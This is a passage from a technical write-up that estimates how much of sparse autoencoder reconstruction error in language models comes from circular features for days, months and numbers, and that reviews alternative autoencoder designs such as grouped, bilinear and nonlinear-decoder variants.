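Even if the autoencoder misses a circle completely, the circle may not count entirely as linear error in real activations, because other features overlap with its plane. Suppose the missed circle supplies 0.02% of the variance over all tokens. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so an average plane holds 0.056% of the variance. If features that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly contribute that much to the circle's plane, a matrix that uses only this plane can predict just 26% of the circle's error, because copying more would add errors on other tokens. The fitted matrix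 can do better by using the other dimensions to estimate what those features contribute, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that some absent features may end up in the nonlinear part of the error.

### An upper limit on the periodic share

The share of the total error that comes from a periodic feature is

share = p · v · r / U

Here p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is present, and v is the feature's variance on those tokens as a fraction of an average token's total variance. r is the fraction of the feature's variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and U is the autoencoder's total FVU. The product p · v · r is the part of U that comes from this feature. The formula assumes that the error on the feature is uncorrelated with the rest of the error.

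The largest possible value of r is 1, for a feature that the autoencoder misses entirely. The other numbers below are assumptions, because no source appears to report p or v for these features. Both rows use U = 0.25.

| Feature | p (assumed) | v (assumed) | Upper limit, r = 1 | Tiled with 7 latents, r = 0.064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar circle | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.08% | 0.005% |
| All periodic features of numerals | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3.6% | 0.23% |

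The last column assumes that, for numerals, the autoencoder tiles each circle in the number code with seven latents. Published autoencoders have latents for weekdays and years, so r is probably well below 1 for those features.

The assumptions would have to be far off for periodic features to dominate the error. With v = 0.3 and U = 0.25, the limit would reach 10% only if numerals made up one token in twelve, and 50% only if they made up two in five. Numerals could be that common in financial tables or a set of arithmetic problems, but hardly in general web text. A better autoencoder has a smaller U, which raises the limit if r stays the same. At U = 0.15, the threshold that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used to select autoencoders, the limit for numerals is 6%.

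The value of p should include every token whose activation contains the feature, not just the words that name a day or number. For example, Llama 3.1 8B still represents the weekday at the full stop of a sentence, and the result of an addition at the last token of the question. If each weekday's circle were also present at full strength on nine later tokens, p would be ten times as large and the calendar limit would be 0.8%. The positional helix in GPT-2 is an extreme case because it is present at every token, but it does not represent numbers or dates.

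A single direction with very large values can also distort the calculation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the error along this direction from the error in everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the total variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

FVU of everything else ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

With w = 0.9, a total FVU of 0.02 would mean that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct 20% of the remaining variance. The formula for the periodic share still works as long as v and U are measured against the same variance. If v excluded the large direction but U included it, the share would be ten times too large.

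The limit leaves out an indirect effect. Michaud and colleagues were concerned that latents used to tile a manifold are unavailable for rarer features. Suppose the circles use 20 more latents than they need in a dictionary of 16,384, the frequency of other features falls as rank^−1.5, and every feature is equally large when present. The error from features missing from the dictionary then rises by about 10/16,384, or 0.06%. Even this indirect effect is small for circles, though it could be much larger for manifolds of higher dimension.

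These limits apply only to days, months and numbers. Many other concepts may also lie on curves or surfaces, including some that appear on far more tokens, so multi-dimensional features as a whole could explain a much larger share of the error.

### Measurements that come close

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* comes closest to measuring r in a language model. It reports a restricted R² for Llama 3.1 8B that levels off at roughly 1 − r. But the published curve averages over many concepts, not only periodic ones. It also comes from specially written prompts, so it can't be used to estimate p or the share of the error on ordinary text.

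In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) separated linear from nonlinear error on specialised text. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders for both Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At similar sparsity, these autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones. Their linear error was smaller, and the remaining error was more purely nonlinear.

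This fits the idea that linear error consists largely of features without a latent, since an autoencoder trained on a narrower subject has more latents for that subject's rare concepts. The error from a circle would change in the same way. It would be mostly linear while the autoencoder has no latents for the circle, then smaller and mostly nonlinear once latents tile it. But many one-dimensional features could produce the same overall change, so the result does not show how many circles are involved.

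A researcher could measure the periodic share with an existing kind of autoencoder. They could find the planes of the known circles with probes, then project the autoencoder's error onto those planes at every token where the features are present. The share is the sum of the projections' squared lengths divided by the sum of the whole error's squared lengths over all tokens. This would avoid estimating p, v, r and U separately.

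### Latents that can represent a whole plane

In the most direct test so far, autoencoders with multi-dimensional latents reconstructed activations worse than those with one-dimensional latents at the same sparsity, the opposite of what we would expect if one-dimensional latents were a major cause of reconstruction error. The test, reported by Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single latents with groups that switch on together. The encoder keeps the groups with the largest total activity, and each coordinate in an active group can take any value, positive or negative, so a group of two can reconstruct a flat circle exactly.

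For GPT-2 small, they gave every autoencoder 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active coordinates per token, which the grouped autoencoder divided into 20 groups of six. They measured how well GPT-2 predicts the next token from the reconstructions, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0% and keeping the original activations scores 100%. The grouped autoencoder scored 98.7%, a TopK autoencoder 99.6% and a BatchTopK autoencoder 99.7%. The grouped autoencoder's shortfall from 100% was about three times TopK's. With half as many decoder directions, it was also roughly three times as large at every sparsity they tested, from 30 to 240 active coordinates.

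One likely reason is that a group of six uses all six coordinates even for a feature that needs only one or two. Twenty groups can represent at most 20 unrelated features per token if each feature has its own group. In the smaller dictionary with 60 active coordinates, groups of two scored 98.2%, better than groups of six (97.3%) but worse than TopK (99.2%).

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained autoencoders on artificial activations in which each point combined four of 256 features. The features had 1 to 16 dimensions. The table shows how much of each feature's variance the autoencoders explained with the same number of active coordinates.

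| Dimensions of the feature | TopK, 64 active | Groups of 16, 64 active | TopK, 32 active | Groups of 8, 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 95.6% | 47.1% | 83.0% |

Groups were clearly better for 16-dimensional features when the budget was small. A month circle and its first ripple need about four dimensions, and with four the TopK autoencoder already explained 98%, so r would be only about 0.02. Real features are rarer and less tidy, but the result suggests that ordinary latents can reconstruct a circle well even if they divide it up.

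In Mistral 7B, the grouped autoencoder explained 98.6% of the variance, with fewer active coordinates and a smaller dictionary than the weekday paper's published autoencoder, which explained 96.7%. However, the older autoencoder used an L1 penalty and a different training setup, and there was no TopK baseline for Mistral, so the improvement may have nothing to do with grouping.

Grouping organised the features better and made periodic ones easier to find, though it made reconstruction somewhat worse. A single group in Mistral contained all twelve months in calendar order around a ring. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi selected either the one group or up to six ordinary latents that best detected a family of words, such as the weekdays. They then trained a classifier to identify the particular word from that selection. Averaged over ten families, the classifier was right 86.2% of the time with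 a group and 68.9% with latents from BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary designs.

### Changing how latents are chosen

Matching pursuit keeps the latents one-dimensional but chooses the active ones more carefully. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the one that best fits what remains. On a circle with seven latents, the first choice leaves 6.4% of the variance unexplained, and the second reduces this to about 0.3%. Some latents may need negative strengths unless the dictionary also contains the opposite directions.

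*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit into the autoencoder's encoder. It reports a higher R² than other designs at comparable sparsity, but only for vision and vision-language models. The closest evidence for language models comes from Engels and colleagues, who applied a related method, gradient pursuit, to already trained Gemma Scope dictionaries. It reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% at the same number of active latents, but barely changed the nonlinear part. A poor choice of latents therefore does not seem to cause most of the nonlinear error, although pursuit might help more if the dictionary were trained with it.

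The output of earlier layers was more informative. Engels and colleagues predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the autoencoder reconstructions of individual earlier components. They did not test whether any of the error they predicted involved numbers or dates.

### Quadratic latents and nonlinear decoders

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained autoencoders on Qwen 3.5 0.8B whose latents respond to products of the activation's entries. The strength of a latent is

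z = xᵀWx

where W is a matrix that the autoencoder learns. If W has one direction, z is the squared projection onto it. If W combines two perpendicular directions equally, z is the squared distance from the centre of their plane, so one latent can detect a circle at any angle.

Dooms and colleagues found that, in every layer they tested, latents that combined several directions gave a lower reconstruction error than latents with one. The error was lower still for latents with no limit on the number of directions. They conclude that multi-dimensional structure is common in the model. Their examples include a latent for years, but they do not calculate how much of the improvement comes from periodic features.

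The error of bilinear autoencoders is also hard to compare with the FVU of an ordinary autoencoder, because they reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ instead of x and their training does not fix the number of active latents. For a circle of radius 1, a single latent that detects the whole plane accounts for only half of the squared norm of xxᵀ. That latent is equally active at every angle, so finding the day or month requires projecting the original activation onto its plane.

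The product table is also the same for x and −x, so January and July would produce the same table if the twelve months lay on a flat ring centred on the origin. Their tables would differ if the months lay on a cone, because the months would share a component that does not change sign.

An autoencoder can also use a nonlinear decoder, so that it doesn't need a latent for every dimension a curve passes through. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed such a model in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* for data that lie on several manifolds. The model adds random noise to each latent and learns how much to add for each input. It then multiplies the latent by one minus the noise level. If a latent is not needed, its noise level approaches 1, which switches it off.

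Lu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the best solutions recover the separate manifolds. They report sparser representations without higher reconstruction error, including for language model activations. That comparison covers the activations as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from circles or helices.
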